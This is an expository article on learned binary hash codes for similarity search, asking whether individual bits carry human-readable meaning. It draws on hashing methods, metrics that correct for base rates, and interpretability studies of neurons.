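# Do individual bits in learned binary codes carry human-readable meaning?

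## What learned binary codes are and what they are trained to do

A binary code, or hash code, is a string of K zeros and ones that a trained model assigns to an item such as a photograph, a sentence or a news article. K is usually between 16 and a few hundred. The model learns to give similar items similar codes. Search systems have used learned codes since the late 2000s because the codes take little memory and a computer can compare them quickly.

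Each position in the string is a bit, and each bit splits the collection into items that have a 1 there (the bit is "on") and items that have a 0. Someone who compares the two groups may be able to name the difference, for instance "has wings" or "about American football", or may see no pattern. The result depends a good deal on how the codes were trained, which in turn depends on what engineers wanted them for.

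### Why store an item as a short string of bits

A modern search system uses a neural network to turn every item into an embedding, a vector of several hundred or a thousand real numbers. The network places items with similar content close together. To answer a query, the system embeds the query too and looks for the stored vectors nearest to it. With millions of items, this search takes a lot of computation.

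Storing vectors for search can take a lot of memory. *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) reports that an index of one million text passages takes 4.10 GB when each passage has a vector of 1,024 32-bit numbers. Keeping only the first 128 numbers of each vector, at one bit each, reduces the index to 0.02 GB.

Binary codes are also faster to compare than vectors of real numbers. The usual distance between two codes is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ. A processor computes it by taking the exclusive-or (XOR) of the codes, which leaves a 1 wherever they differ, and counting the 1s. In *Semantic Hashing* (2007), Salakhutdinov and Hinton took 3.6 milliseconds to compare a query with a million documents using 128-bit codes, and 72 milliseconds using 128 real numbers per document.

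A short code can also serve as an address, which removes the need for most comparisons. The system puts each item into a bucket labelled with its code, and at query time it goes straight to the bucket labelled with the query's code. Ordinary hashing tries to keep items from sharing a bucket. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Survey on Learning to Hash* that learning to hash has nearly the opposite aim, which is for near items to share a bucket and distant ones not to. If the first bucket holds too few items, the system checks the buckets whose codes differ from the query's by one bit, then by two bits, and so on.

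Salakhutdinov and Hinton tried this with 20-bit codes on 402,207 Reuters news stories. Flipping up to four bits reaches 6,196 addresses, which together held about 2,500 stories, and the program retrieved that shortlist in about half a millisecond. The method doesn't scale to long codes, because flipping up to four bits of a 64-bit code reaches about 679,000 addresses. Systems with long codes therefore tend to compare the query with every code, or to cut the code into pieces and look up each piece separately.

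All this saving costs accuracy, so most systems use the codes only to find candidates and then re-rank those with the original vectors.

### From an item to a code

To produce a learned binary code, a network first turns an item into a feature vector. A second, usually much smaller function turns that vector into K real-valued scores, one per bit. A threshold then turns each score into a 1 or a 0, and the K results in order are the code.

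*Image Hashing via Cross-View Code Alignment in the Age of Foundation Models* (Moummad, Zaher and colleagues, 2025) follows this outline almost exactly. Its method adds a network of two or three layers on top of a large pretrained image network, and the added network outputs 16, 32 or 64 scores. A bit is 1 if its score, squashed into the range from 0 to 1, is at least 0.5. In the simplest methods, the second function is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so the bit records which side of a flat boundary the feature vector is on.

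Here is an invented example with three photographs and eight bits. The threshold is zero.

| Photograph | Scores | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Gull | 1.3, −0.4, 0.2, 2.1, −1.7, 0.6, −0.9, −0.3 | 10110100 |
| Tern | 0.9, −1.1, −0.1, 1.8, −2.0, 0.7, −0.5, −0.8 | 10010100 |
| Fire engine | −0.7, −0.6, 1.4, −1.2, 0.8, 0.5, 1.9, −1.0 | 00101110 |

The gull and the tern differ only in the third position, so their Hamming distance is 1. The gull and the fire engine differ in the first, fourth, fifth and seventh positions, so their distance is 4. The tern and the fire engine differ in those four positions and the third, so their distance is 5. A search that starts from the gull correctly returns the tern first.

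On the third bit, the two birds have almost the same score, 0.2 and −0.1, but the threshold falls between them, so the gull ends up on the same side as the fire engine. Engineers call this quantization error. *A Survey on Deep Text Hashing* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the common remedies, which include a penalty during training that pushes scores away from the threshold.

The threshold doesn't have to be zero. Some methods use each score's median over the training set, so each bit is on for half of the training items. Salakhutdinov and Hinton used a threshold of 0.1 because their activations, which ranged from 0 to 1, clustered near 0.

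Thresholding makes training difficult. Networks learn by making small changes to their weights and tracking the effect on a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing, but a small change in a score rarely changes the thresholded bit. Designers address this by replacing the threshold with a smooth approximation, or by adding noise to the scores so that only large positive or negative values reliably produce the intended bit.

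### Where the training signal comes from

Some codes need no training signal. In the random hyperplane method, which *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) traces to Charikar's 2002 work, the system draws K random boundaries through the feature space and records which side of each one an item falls on. These random codes are the usual baseline for learned codes.

A second kind of signal is similarity in the original space: items whose feature vectors lie close together should get codes that lie close together. Weiss, Torralba and Fergus, in *Spectral Hashing* (2008), wrote this down as a sum to minimise,

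$$\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2, \qquad W_{ij}=e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/\varepsilon^2},$$

where $x_i$ is the feature vector of item $i$, $y_i$ is its code (written with −1 and 1 in place of 0 and 1), and $\varepsilon$ sets how close two items must be to count as similar. The squared difference between two such codes is four times their Hamming distance. Close pairs get a weight near 1 and distant pairs a weight near 0, so the sum is small when neighbours have nearly the same code.

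Codes can also be learned through reconstruction. An autoencoder passes an item through a narrow layer of K units and is trained to reconstruct the item from their outputs. Thresholding those outputs gives the code. This method needs no labels or measure of similarity. The drawback, as He and colleagues note for text, is that a network can lower its reconstruction error by getting frequent but unimportant words right.

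If the items come with class labels, such as the topic of an article or the species in a photograph, the designer can train the codes so that a classifier can recover the label from them, or so that items of the same class get nearby codes and items of different classes get distant ones. Labels usually help retrieval a lot. He and colleagues compared methods on 20 Newsgroups, a standard collection of forum posts on 20 topics. Of the top 100 results, 64 percent were on the query's topic with the best 32-bit codes trained without labels, compared with 88 percent with the best trained with labels.

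Attribute labels are the most demanding kind. An attribute is a property that people can name and judge present or absent, such as "striped" or "has a beak". Someone lists the attributes and marks each one as present or absent for every training item. The designer then trains the bits to match these marks, often with one bit per attribute.

Giving every item the same code can trivially satisfy a training signal based on similarity. In *Spectral Hashing*, it brings the sum to zero, its lowest possible value. Weiss and colleagues prevented this with two requirements that have since become customary. Bit balance requires each bit to be on for a set share of the items, usually half. Uncorrelatedness requires zero correlation between every pair of bits, so that no bit repeats another.

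Both requirements exist for efficiency, but they also limit what a bit can stand for. They matter in practice, since the codes collapsed when Moummad and colleagues removed the loss term that spreads them out.

### Semantic hashing and its descendants

Salakhutdinov and Hinton introduced the idea of learning such codes with a deep network, which they called "semantic hashing", in a 2007 conference paper. The journal version, *Semantic hashing*, followed in July 2009. They represented each document by its counts of 2,000 common words and trained an autoencoder to rebuild those counts from the code layer, adding noise to the code units to force them towards 0 or 1. The 128-bit codes retrieved documents better than 128 real numbers per document from latent semantic analysis, a standard linear method of the time. Salakhutdinov and Hinton acknowledged that although documents with similar codes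 have similar content, documents with similar content can still have very different codes.

Binary codes are widely used in 2025 and 2026, for much the same reasons as in 2007. He et al. list uses in searching for similar news stories, academic papers, program code and school exercises. *Compact Hypercube Embeddings for Fast Text-based Wildlife Observation Retrieval* (2026) uses them to match written queries with records of animals.

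Much of the new demand for binary codes comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and adds them to a language model's prompt. Many of these systems keep only the sign of each dimension of an ordinary text embedding instead of training a code. This cuts storage by a factor of 32. *SQLite is Enough. Lexical, Semantic, and Hybrid Search with scrydb* (2026) describes how it also makes searching by meaning practical in an ordinary small database. Any meaning a bit has in such a code is the meaning of that dimension's sign.

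In *HAKARI-Bench*, Tateno (2026) tested 33 embedding models on 551 search tasks and found that one-bit embeddings lowered ranking quality by an average of 6.50 points on a 100-point scale. Re-ranking the top 100 results with the original vectors reduced the loss to 0.93 points.

Learned codes can do better than sign codes with fewer bits. *Spruce* (Hua and Xiao, 2026) describes a search service whose servers never see the documents or the query unencrypted. Arithmetic on encrypted data is so slow that comparing a query with a million full embeddings took over nine minutes, but with learned 128-bit codes it took about half a second. Those codes also beat 768-bit sign codes on three of four document collections.

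Some methods also use binary codes inside language models, to estimate from the Hamming distance between codes which earlier words in a long text matter for the next one. *HHR* (2026) points out that these methods overestimate the relevance of some words and underestimate that of others, because a code keeps only the signs of the numbers it encodes and discards their sizes.

### What the training goals leave open

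In their 2007 paper, Salakhutdinov and Hinton also compared a binary code to the way fast search engines intersect sets. To answer a two-word query, a search engine finds the set of documents that contain each word and keeps the overlap. A binary code works the same way, they wrote, because each bit marks a set of about half the documents and the full K-bit code picks out the intersection of K such sets. In keyword search, each set is named by its word, but the sets behind a learned code have no names, since training produced whichever K sets gave a good result together.

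In a 2013 lecture, *Image retrieval using multilayer neural networks*, Hinton proposed training one code on pictures and their captions together, because the captions should help the network find more meaningful features, such as "contains an animal" or "indoor image". He suggested this as further work and did not test it in the lecture.

The usual loss functions contain nothing that would make individual bits human-readable. Wang and colleagues say the basic rule for designing a loss function is to preserve the order of similarity, so that a search with the codes returns the same results as a search in the original space. This rule constrains the distances between whole codes. Reconstruction also uses all K bits together, as does a classifier that predicts a label from the code. Training on attribute labels is the exception, at least when the designer ties each attribute to its own bit.

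Tests of the finished codes also don't check what individual bits mean. The standard measure counts how many of the top results share a class label with the query. Moummad and colleagues also looked at individual searches. With 16-bit codes, a picture of a zebra brought back a varied set of other zebras, while the original 768-number features had mostly brought back near-copies of the same picture. So the 16 bits together hold something very like "zebra", but the result is equally compatible with one bit meaning "striped" and with none of the bits having a meaning anyone could describe.

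The same doubt arises with the gull, the tern and the fire engine. Four of the eight bits separate the two birds from the vehicle, and any of the four could mean "is a bird", "has no wheels", "photographed against the sky", or some mixture of colour and texture that has no name. The search uses only the Hamming distances, which are the same whichever of these the bits encode.

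## What it would mean for a bit to be readable

Suppose someone looks at the codes of the gull, the tern and the fire engine and says that the fourth bit means "is a bird". This could be a claim about how well the bit matches labels, what people see in the two groups of photographs it separates, how it behaves on other photographs, what training tends to produce, or how the search uses it. The claim can be true in only some of these senses.

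### Five claims and a test for each

| Claim | What it says of a bit called "is a bird" | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The bit is on for photographs with the label "bird" and off for the others | Compare bit and label over many items, with a score that allows for how common birds are |
| Naming | People who look at the two groups come up with "bird" themselves | Show several people items from both groups and count how many give the same answer |
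| Prediction | The name tells people whether the bit is on for a new photograph | Give people the name and new items, have them guess the bit, and count both kinds of error |
| Recurrence | Training again produces a bit that splits the items the same way | Retrain from another random start and look for the best match among the new bits |
| Use | The system's output depends on the bit in the way "bird" suggests | Change only this bit and see what happens to the output |

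For a bit to be readable, people must be able to name the attribute that separates its two groups and use that name to predict which group new items belong to. Checking whether a bit agrees with existing labels is a convenient way to find a candidate name, but it depends on what someone thought to label. For example, a bit that means "photographed against the sky" matches nothing in a list of bird species. Recurrence (whether the meaning reappears in other training runs) and use (whether the meaning makes any difference) are separate questions.

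A plausible name for a unit can be a poor predictor of when the unit is active. Researchers had used GPT-4 to describe what activates each of about 300,000 neurons (single units) in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the highly rated descriptions on new sentences. On average, a neuron was active for 64 percent of the words and phrases that its description covered, and the description covered 50 percent of what activated the neuron. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active for Wednesday but not for Thursday, and also for something in a sentence about Philadelphia.

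The original ratings missed such errors because each was based on only ten snippets of text, the five that activated the neuron most and five random ones. Sentences that fit the description but leave the neuron inactive may be rare in random text, so ten snippets will seldom include one. A test of prediction must deliberately include these cases, along with items that turn the bit on without fitting its description.

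To check whether a bit recurs in a new training run, the tester has to correlate it with every bit from that run over the same items and keep the strongest correlation, positive or negative. Comparing bits at the same position doesn't work, because training assigns positions arbitrarily and may swap 0 and 1.

Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a language model's internal activations from a few active features out of many, can learn different features each time they are trained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random start and found that runs with 131,000 features each, trained on the model Llama 3 8B, shared just 30 percent of them. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 smaller autoencoders on GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in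 about 75 percent of the other runs, but few features were near that average, since many recurred in almost every run and a smaller group in almost none. Even the features in that smaller group spanned much the same region of the activation space in every run, so training seems to have found the same region each time but divided it into different features. If learned binary codes behave like this, retraining could reproduce what a group of bits represents together without reproducing any of the individual bits.

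A method with no random step produces the same bits every time it is trained on the same items, whether or not the bits are readable, so the fair test is to retrain it on a different sample of items.

The effect of a single bit on search results is easy to work out. If the gull's fourth bit flips from 1 to 0, every stored item with a 1 there moves one step away from the query and every item with a 0 moves one step closer, so the results shift towards items with the bit off. Whether these look less like birds depends on whether the bit's name is accurate for the gull's near neighbours, which may well be borderline cases.

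Language models are harder, because later layers may not use a feature that earlier layers computed. Huang and colleagues tested this by swapping neuron values. If a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024, the experimenter gives a supposed "years" neuron the value it has for the year 2000 and checks whether the answer becomes 2001. In tasks about verb tenses and capital cities, groups of neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions had about as much effect as random groups of the same size. Number-related neurons did somewhat better. Changing a single neuron did not change the answer in any task.

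### What people can read when single bits are unreadable

Two bits are enough to tell four kinds of photograph apart, and there are several ways to assign them.

| Photograph | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Gull | 00 | 00 |
| Tern | 01 | 11 |
| Fire engine | 10 | 01 |
| Bus | 11 | 10 |

In code A, the first bit means "is a vehicle". In code B, the first bit groups the tern with the bus and the second groups the tern with the fire engine, and neither grouping has an obvious name. A simple probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the bits, can still pick out any one of the four kinds perfectly from either code. So if a probe trained on codes for news text recovers the topic, the codes contain information about the topic, but the individual bits may or may not have readable meanings.

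Code B also contains "is a vehicle", since the vehicles are the photographs whose two bits differ. If the four kinds are equally common, neither bit alone is correlated with the attribute, but the two together determine it. Checking bits against labels one at a time would miss this.

If code B were part of a longer code, its two bits would form a readable block. Anyone with the four-line key could identify the kind of object, but only by reading both bits together. The key doubles in length with each added bit, so a block of ten bits needs 1,024 entries, while ten individually readable bits need only ten names.

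A readable profile is weaker still. For example, people might see at a glance that every photograph with the code 10110100 shows a gull in flight. But a 64-bit code has about 18 billion billion possible profiles, so in most collections a profile that occurs may belong to only one item, and describing the profile then just means describing that item. Even when many items share a profile, describing what they have in common doesn't show what each bit contributes.

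### The base-rate trap

The obvious measure of agreement, the share of items on which bit and label match, can mislead when an attribute is rare. If 5 percent of items have the attribute, a bit that is always off matches the label 95 percent of the time but carries no information. A bit that is on for half of the items can match at most 55 percent of the time, because even if it is on for every item with the attribute, it is also on for another 45 percent of the collection.

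More generally, let $p$ be the attribute's prevalence, $q$ the share of items for which the bit is on, and $r$ the share with both. Then

$$\text{agreement} = 1-p-q+2r \;\le\; 1-|p-q|,$$

because $r$ can't exceed the smaller of $p$ and $q$. Raw agreement therefore depends heavily on whether the bit is on about as often as the attribute is present, which says little about whether they coincide.

Three other scores avoid this. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the items with the attribute that have the bit on, and the items without it that have the bit off. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation for two yes/no variables. If $a$ items have both the bit on and the attribute present, $d$ have neither, and $b$ and $c$ count the two kinds of mismatch, then

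$$\phi=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing the bit reduces the uncertainty about the attribute. For an attribute with 5 percent prevalence, that uncertainty starts at 0.29 bits of information.

The table below gives the scores for 1,000 items, 50 of which have the attribute. Phi is undefined for a bit that never changes, so the table follows the usual convention of counting it as zero.

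| Bit | Agreement | Balanced accuracy | Phi | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always off | 95% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| On for 500 items, 25 of them with the attribute | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| On for 500 items, including all 50 | 55% | 76% | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| On for 100 items, including all 50 | 95% | 97% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| On for 50 items, including 40 of the 50 | 98% | 89% | 0.79 | 0.17 |

The useless bit has the same raw agreement as a bit that is on for every item with the attribute. The other scores clearly separate these two bits, but they rank the last two bits differently. Phi seems the better guide to readability here because half of the 100 items in the fourth row lack the attribute, so the attribute's name would describe that group poorly.

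Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 such scores. They started from the correct labels for a unit and either removed half of the positive ones at random or added as many false ones. A sound score should drop in both cases. Plain accuracy failed both checks. Balanced accuracy failed one check or the other, depending on whether the unit or the label was treated as the truth, and the failures came mainly from rare concepts. Correlation passed both checks and was also the best score at identifying the right name for units whose function was already known.

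A phi that looks meaningful can arise by chance when many pairs are compared. Comparing 64 bits with 300 attributes gives 19,200 pairs. With 1,000 items and bits that are each on for half of them, the strongest pair would reach a phi of roughly 0.13 even if no bit were related to any attribute. Choosing the match on one set of items and reporting its phi on another avoids this problem.

### Asking people for names

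Agreement tests can only find attributes already on a list. Parikh and Grauman (2011), in *Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes*, instead started from the splits and asked people what each one meant. They wanted attributes that people could name and that would also help a program tell categories apart, and they described these aims as apparently at odds.

Each candidate was a hyperplane, the kind of flat boundary that defines a bit in the simplest hashing methods. Parikh and Grauman used two image collections, one of eight kinds of outdoor scene and one of eight animals, with either colour or a summary of the picture's layout as features. For every set of two or more categories in a collection, a program split the set into two groups and fitted a boundary between them, which gave 247 candidates for each collection and type of feature.

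For each candidate, 20 online workers saw a collage of photographs running from one side of the boundary to the other. They named the property that changed from left to right and rated it from 1 ("very subtle") to 4 ("obvious"). A split counted as nameable if its average rating was above 3. Names for these splits included "congested", "green" and "spotted". One split that fell short had elephants, lions, polar bears and sheep on one side and gorillas, giraffes and giant pandas on the other. For the 50 most obvious splits, about 12 of the 20 workers gave the same word, compared with about 6 for the 50 subtlest.

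Parikh and Grauman also guessed that nameable splits resemble each other. They fitted a statistical model to the weights and constants that define the nameable splits and used it to predict whether a new split would be nameable. The predictions were better than chance for both collections and both types of feature. The program could then collect more names from the same amount of human effort by skipping unpromising splits. A later automatic score for how meaningful hash bits are relies on a similar assumption.

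This is good evidence that people can name some machine-made splits and struggle with others. It is weaker evidence of how many they can name, because the workers had to look for a pattern every time and could not answer "unnameable". For the subtlest splits, six people in 20 agreed on a word, but this may partly reflect how readily people find something to say. Comparison with random splits would have helped to settle that. The candidate splits also kept the chosen categories whole where possible, while a hash bit can divide a category.

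The study didn't test prediction by giving people a name and asking them to sort new photographs, but the program did use the names to describe animals that weren't in its training data. In Parikh and Grauman's *Interactive Discovery of Task-Specific Nameable Attributes*, a short companion paper, the program describes a zebra as "black", "white" and "long-neck".

### How picked examples mislead

Parikh and Grauman chose the photographs in each collage by a fixed rule and included examples from both sides of the boundary. A more common check is to show people only the items that activate a unit most. Oikarinen and colleagues say this may be the most common check for neurons. Almost any direction can look meaningful when people see only its top items.

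In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used sentences that Google's language model BERT had turned into vectors. They collected the ten highest-scoring sentences for each of 25 neurons and each of 33 random directions, and drew 29 sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators, who didn't know which sets were random draws, looked for a shared pattern in each set. Both found one for 80 percent of the neurons, 82 percent of the random directions and 14 percent of the random sets.

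BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the sentences farthest along any direction tend to be similar. What they have in common changes with the collection. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer site were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described dated events, and those from novels described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. The random hyperplane method makes its bits from random directions, so most of those bits would probably also seem meaningful if judged by their top ten sentences.

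Images can mislead in the same way. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, describe a unit in the image classifier AlexNet for which 59 of the top 60 photographs show monarch butterflies. Calling it a "monarch butterfly detector" would still be misleading. The top 60 included only 5 percent of the collection's 1,241 monarch photographs, and another 72 didn't activate the unit at all. At the lower threshold that best separated monarchs from everything else, balanced accuracy was 91 percent, but over 99 percent of the photographs above that threshold showed something else. Monarchs made up fewer than 2 in 1,000 photographs, so the base-rate trap applies here too, and using balanced accuracy doesn't avoid it.

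Single units can still match human concepts better than random combinations of units do. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, concluded from top-scoring images that random combinations of units are as meaningful as the units themselves. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tested this with labelled concepts by randomly rotating the space so that each new unit was a mixture of old ones, and the match with the concepts fell significantly. Gale and colleagues, however, examined three units that this method had rated as the best bus detectors in their networks and found them no more selective than the units in AlexNet.

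The top-scoring items are an especially poor sample for binary codes, because a photograph that barely turns a bit on counts as much as the one with the highest score. People should see random items with the bit on and random items with it off, including those close to the threshold. They should also see the same display for random bits, without knowing which bits are learned and which are random.

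Automatic naming needs the random comparison just as much. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept parts of an autoencoder at or near their random starting values. Its features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 after full training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), features from language models with random weights often scored about as well as features from trained ones. The random models' features tended to respond to one or a few particular words or word fragments, so some of their names may have been accurate. A bit that responded this way would be readable, but not because of training.

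## Why preserving distances does not select readable bits

A simple argument says that training a code for search won't favour readable bits:

1. Training rewards a set of bits for the distances it gives between items.
2. Many different sets of bits give about equally good distances.
3. Training therefore has no tendency to arrive at a readable set instead of one of the others.

If the argument is right, readable bits can still appear, but only by luck or because of something other than the distances. The argument depends mostly on the claim that many sets of bits preserve distances equally well, which is much truer of some methods than of others.

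### What the loss measures

*Spectral Hashing* minimises a sum in which each bit adds a penalty for every pair of similar items it separates. Wang, Zhang and Si (2013) build on this sum in *Weighted Hashing for Fast Large Scale Similarity Search*. They note that most methods count all bits equally, while theirs gives more weight to bits whose scores vary more across the collection. But a bit that means "has wings" still gets no advantage over a bit with no readable meaning if their scores vary by the same amount and they separate similar pairs equally often.

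A boundary that cuts through a tight group of similar photographs raises the loss more than one that passes between groups. This does not select readable bits. Such groups often have names, but a bit has to put several groups on each side, and most ways of doing that have no name.

### Random boundaries preserve distances too

The random hyperplane method chooses its bits without using the data. *Comparing apples to apples in the evaluation of binary coding methods* (Rastegari, Fakhraei and colleagues, 2014) describes a version in which every boundary passes through the centre of the data.

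Take two vectors at an angle θ. The boundary crosses the plane that contains them in a line through the origin, and every orientation of this line is equally likely. The line separates the two vectors if it falls within the angle between them. Since a line can turn through 180 degrees, or π radians, before it repeats itself,

$$P(\text{a bit differs})=\frac{\theta}{\pi}.$$

A random hyperplane separates two vectors 60 degrees apart with probability one third. In a 64-bit code, their expected Hamming distance is therefore 21.3, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{64\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23}\approx 3.8$. With 64 new hyperplanes, about 21 bits will again differ. With 1,024 bits, the expected distance is 341 and the standard deviation is 15, so the standard deviation falls from 5.9 to 1.5 percent of the code length.

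Bits from one draw are almost unrelated to bits from the other. If the items are spread evenly in all directions of a 1,000-dimensional space, the best match for a given bit among 64 newly drawn ones will typically have a phi of only about 0.05. The matches would be somewhat closer in real collections, which are less evenly spread. But a name that happened to fit one of the old bits would probably fit none of the new ones, even though both codes estimate the same angles.

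Random bits are also competitive in practice if the code is long enough. Rastegari and colleagues argued that many published comparisons were unfair because some methods preserve angles and others preserve straight-line distances. When they corrected for this on three image collections, random boundaries with a random offset from the centre beat the learned methods for straight-line distances at long code lengths.

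When codes are short, random hyperplanes produce too much error in the distances, and fitting the boundaries to the data works better. Random hyperplanes therefore can't show whether preserving distances selects readable bits in a 32-bit code.

### Iterative Quantization and the free rotation

A standard way to fit the boundaries is Iterative Quantization (ITQ), which Gong and Lazebnik introduced in *Iterative Quantization* (2011). ITQ is still used, for example in *Leveraging Binary Hashing for Scalable Index Assignment in Semantic Communications* (2026), which includes it alongside random hyperplanes.

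1. Subtract the average feature vector from every item, so that the data are centred on zero.
2. Find the K principal components, which are the perpendicular directions along which the items vary most. Each item now has K scores.
3. Rotate the space of scores at random.
4. Assign each item to the nearest corner of a cube whose corners have only −1s and 1s as coordinates. The signs of the item's scores give this corner.
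5. Hold these assignments fixed and compute the rotation that brings the items closest to their corners.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 (Gong and Lazebnik used 50 rounds), then take the signs as the code.

If $V$ holds the items' scores, $R$ is the rotation and $B$ holds the codes, steps 4 and 5 reduce the quantization error

$$\lVert B-VR\rVert_F^2,$$

which is the total squared distance between the items and their corners. Neither step can increase the error, but the procedure may settle on a rotation that is only better than its neighbours. Another random start can then give different bits.

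The first few principal components carry much more information than the rest, yet each component gets one bit. The rotation addresses this by spreading the variation more evenly over the bits.

Gong and Lazebnik were free to rotate because their first two steps don't single out any particular set of axes. They wanted balanced, uncorrelated bits, which are hard to optimise directly, so they replaced the bits with the scores and maximised the variance of those. If one set of K perpendicular directions is the best by this measure, every rotation of it is equally good. Rotation also leaves all distances between the score vectors as they were,

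$$\lVert Rx-Ry\rVert=\lVert x-y\rVert,$$

which *Simultaneous Compression and Quantization* (2018) gives as a reason why ITQ's codes preserve the local structure of the data so well.

The bits, however, do change. Suppose two photographs have the scores (2, 1) and (2, −1). They are 2 units apart, and their codes are 11 and 10. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the scores are about (0.7, 2.1) and (2.1, 0.7). The photographs are still 2 units apart, but both codes are now 11, so the Hamming distance between them has fallen from 1 to 0. With many bits, such changes tend to average out, because a random rotation turns each bit into a random-hyperplane bit in the space of scores, and the expected distance is again $K\theta/\pi$.

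In Gong and Lazebnik's tests on small photographs, principal components with a random rotation beat every other method except full ITQ at most code lengths. ITQ's fitted rotation did better, but its advantage shrank as codes got longer. Some rotations are therefore better than others, but the measure used to distinguish them is quantization error, which doesn't take into account what the bits mean.

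The same freedom applies to the sign codes that many retrieval systems make from text embeddings. If the training loss depends only on the angles between embeddings, rotating all of them together leaves the loss unchanged but gives every item a new sign code.

### A case where named bits did worse

In the journal version of the ITQ paper, Gong, Lazebnik and colleagues trained 950 classifiers, each for one category of photograph, and used their scores as features. Thresholding each score gives a 950-bit code in which every bit has a category's name. Rotating the scores before thresholding mixes the categories within each bit. They tested the codes on photographs from 50 other categories, counting how many of the top 50 results belonged to the query's category.

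| Version of the 950 scores | Top 50 results in the right category |
|---|---|
| Original real numbers | 39.2% |
| Thresholded directly, one named category per bit | 31.5% |
| Random hyperplanes | 36.3% |
| Random rotation, then thresholded | 37.1% |
| ITQ rotation, then thresholded | 39.0% |

Retrieval with the named bits scored more than five points lower than retrieval with bits from a random rotation, so a designer who chose the code by its retrieval results would have rejected the named bits. The named bits may not have been fully readable, however. None of the test photographs belonged to any of the 950 categories, so a bit could at best mean that a photograph looked like the bit's category, and nobody tested whether people could predict its value. Some of the gap may also come from where the thresholds fell, since a bit that is off for nearly every new photograph contributes little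 to a search.

### Fixed codes leave much less freedom

Once every item has its code, very few changes to the bits preserve all the Hamming distances.

A re-encoding that preserves the distance between every two of the $2^K$ possible profiles can only reorder and flip bits. We can flip some bits of its output so that the all-zero profile goes to itself, and this doesn't change any distances. A profile with a single 1 is at distance 1 from the all-zero profile, so it must then go to a profile with a single 1. The re-encoding therefore reorders the positions of these 1s. Every other profile is closer to the single-1 profiles whose 1 it shares, so its distances to them determine where it goes, and its bits are reordered in the same way.

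Such changes don't make a bit harder to read. For example, if the fourth bit means "is a bird", it can move to the ninth position or be flipped to mean "is not a bird".

The proof requires all the profiles, but a small collection contains only a few of them. In both codes below, every pair of photographs is at distance 2.

| Photograph | Code C | Code D |
|---|---|---|
| Gull | 0000 | 1000 |
| Tern | 0011 | 0100 |
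| Fire engine | 0101 | 0010 |
| Bus | 0110 | 0001 |

In code C, the second bit means "is a vehicle", the third and fourth each pair a bird with a vehicle, and the first is never on. In code D, every bit picks out one kind of photograph. Reordering or flipping bits cannot turn one code into the other. This extra freedom disappears as the profiles used in a collection become more varied, so for a large collection nearly all the freedom exists before the threshold is applied.

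### Data that sit at the corners of a cube

The threshold can also make one rotation fit better than others. Suppose that K yes/no factors generate the data, and that the feature vectors lie close to the corners of a cube tilted by an unknown rotation. If the items occupy all the corners, ITQ's error is near zero when the cube is aligned with the axes. Any further rotation moves items away from the corners of the aligned cube, unless it only reorders or reverses the axes. Minimising the error could therefore recover the factors. If people had names for those factors, the bits would be readable, even though ITQ does not optimise for readability.

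Gong and Lazebnik illustrate a mild form of this with synthetic two-dimensional clusters. Boundaries aligned with the principal components cut through clusters and give an average error of 1.00. A random rotation lowers the error to 0.93, and the fitted rotation lowers it to 0.88 and keeps the clusters whole.

Their photographs seem to have had much less of this structure. The fitted rotation was only slightly better than a random one at retrieving photographs of the same class, and a strong cube structure should have produced a large difference. Principal component analysis can also discard a factor before the rotation, because a rare attribute usually adds little variance and its direction may not be among the first K components.

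Keeping clusters whole isn't enough to make a bit readable either. The photographs came from 11 classes, six of animals and five of vehicles. Eleven classes can be divided into two groups in 1,023 ways, 462 of which put six classes in one group and five in the other. Only one of these separates animals from vehicles. Most of the others put frogs with trucks or cats with ships. A bit that matches one of those divisions can have the same value throughout each cluster and still have no short name.

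Later theory shows that a weaker structure than a cube can be enough. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (2023) assumes that the density of the data jumps at certain values of each factor, whatever the other factors are. For instance, a tax on engines above two litres might make cars just over the limit rare in every colour and make. Such jumps remain after any smooth, reversible distortion of the data. A model that aligns them with its axes recovers which interval each factor falls in, up to the order and direction of the axes. In a test with a linear mixture of factors, the method found the correct grid, while FastICA, a standard search for independent components, left the factors rotated and sheared.

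*Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) turned the theory into a training loss for neural networks. On Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes with six known factors such as wall colour and object size, the method scored 80.3 out of 100 for separating the factors, compared with 70.6 and 69.7 for two earlier methods. The researchers chose the training settings by this same score, which requires knowing the true factors. A hash designer with unlabelled photographs couldn't choose settings this way and wouldn't know whether the photographs have such jumps.

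### Do discrete variables separate factors better?

The methods so far apply the threshold after the main learning is done. A network can also learn with discrete values from the start, in which case the grid of allowed values may influence which factors end up on which axes.

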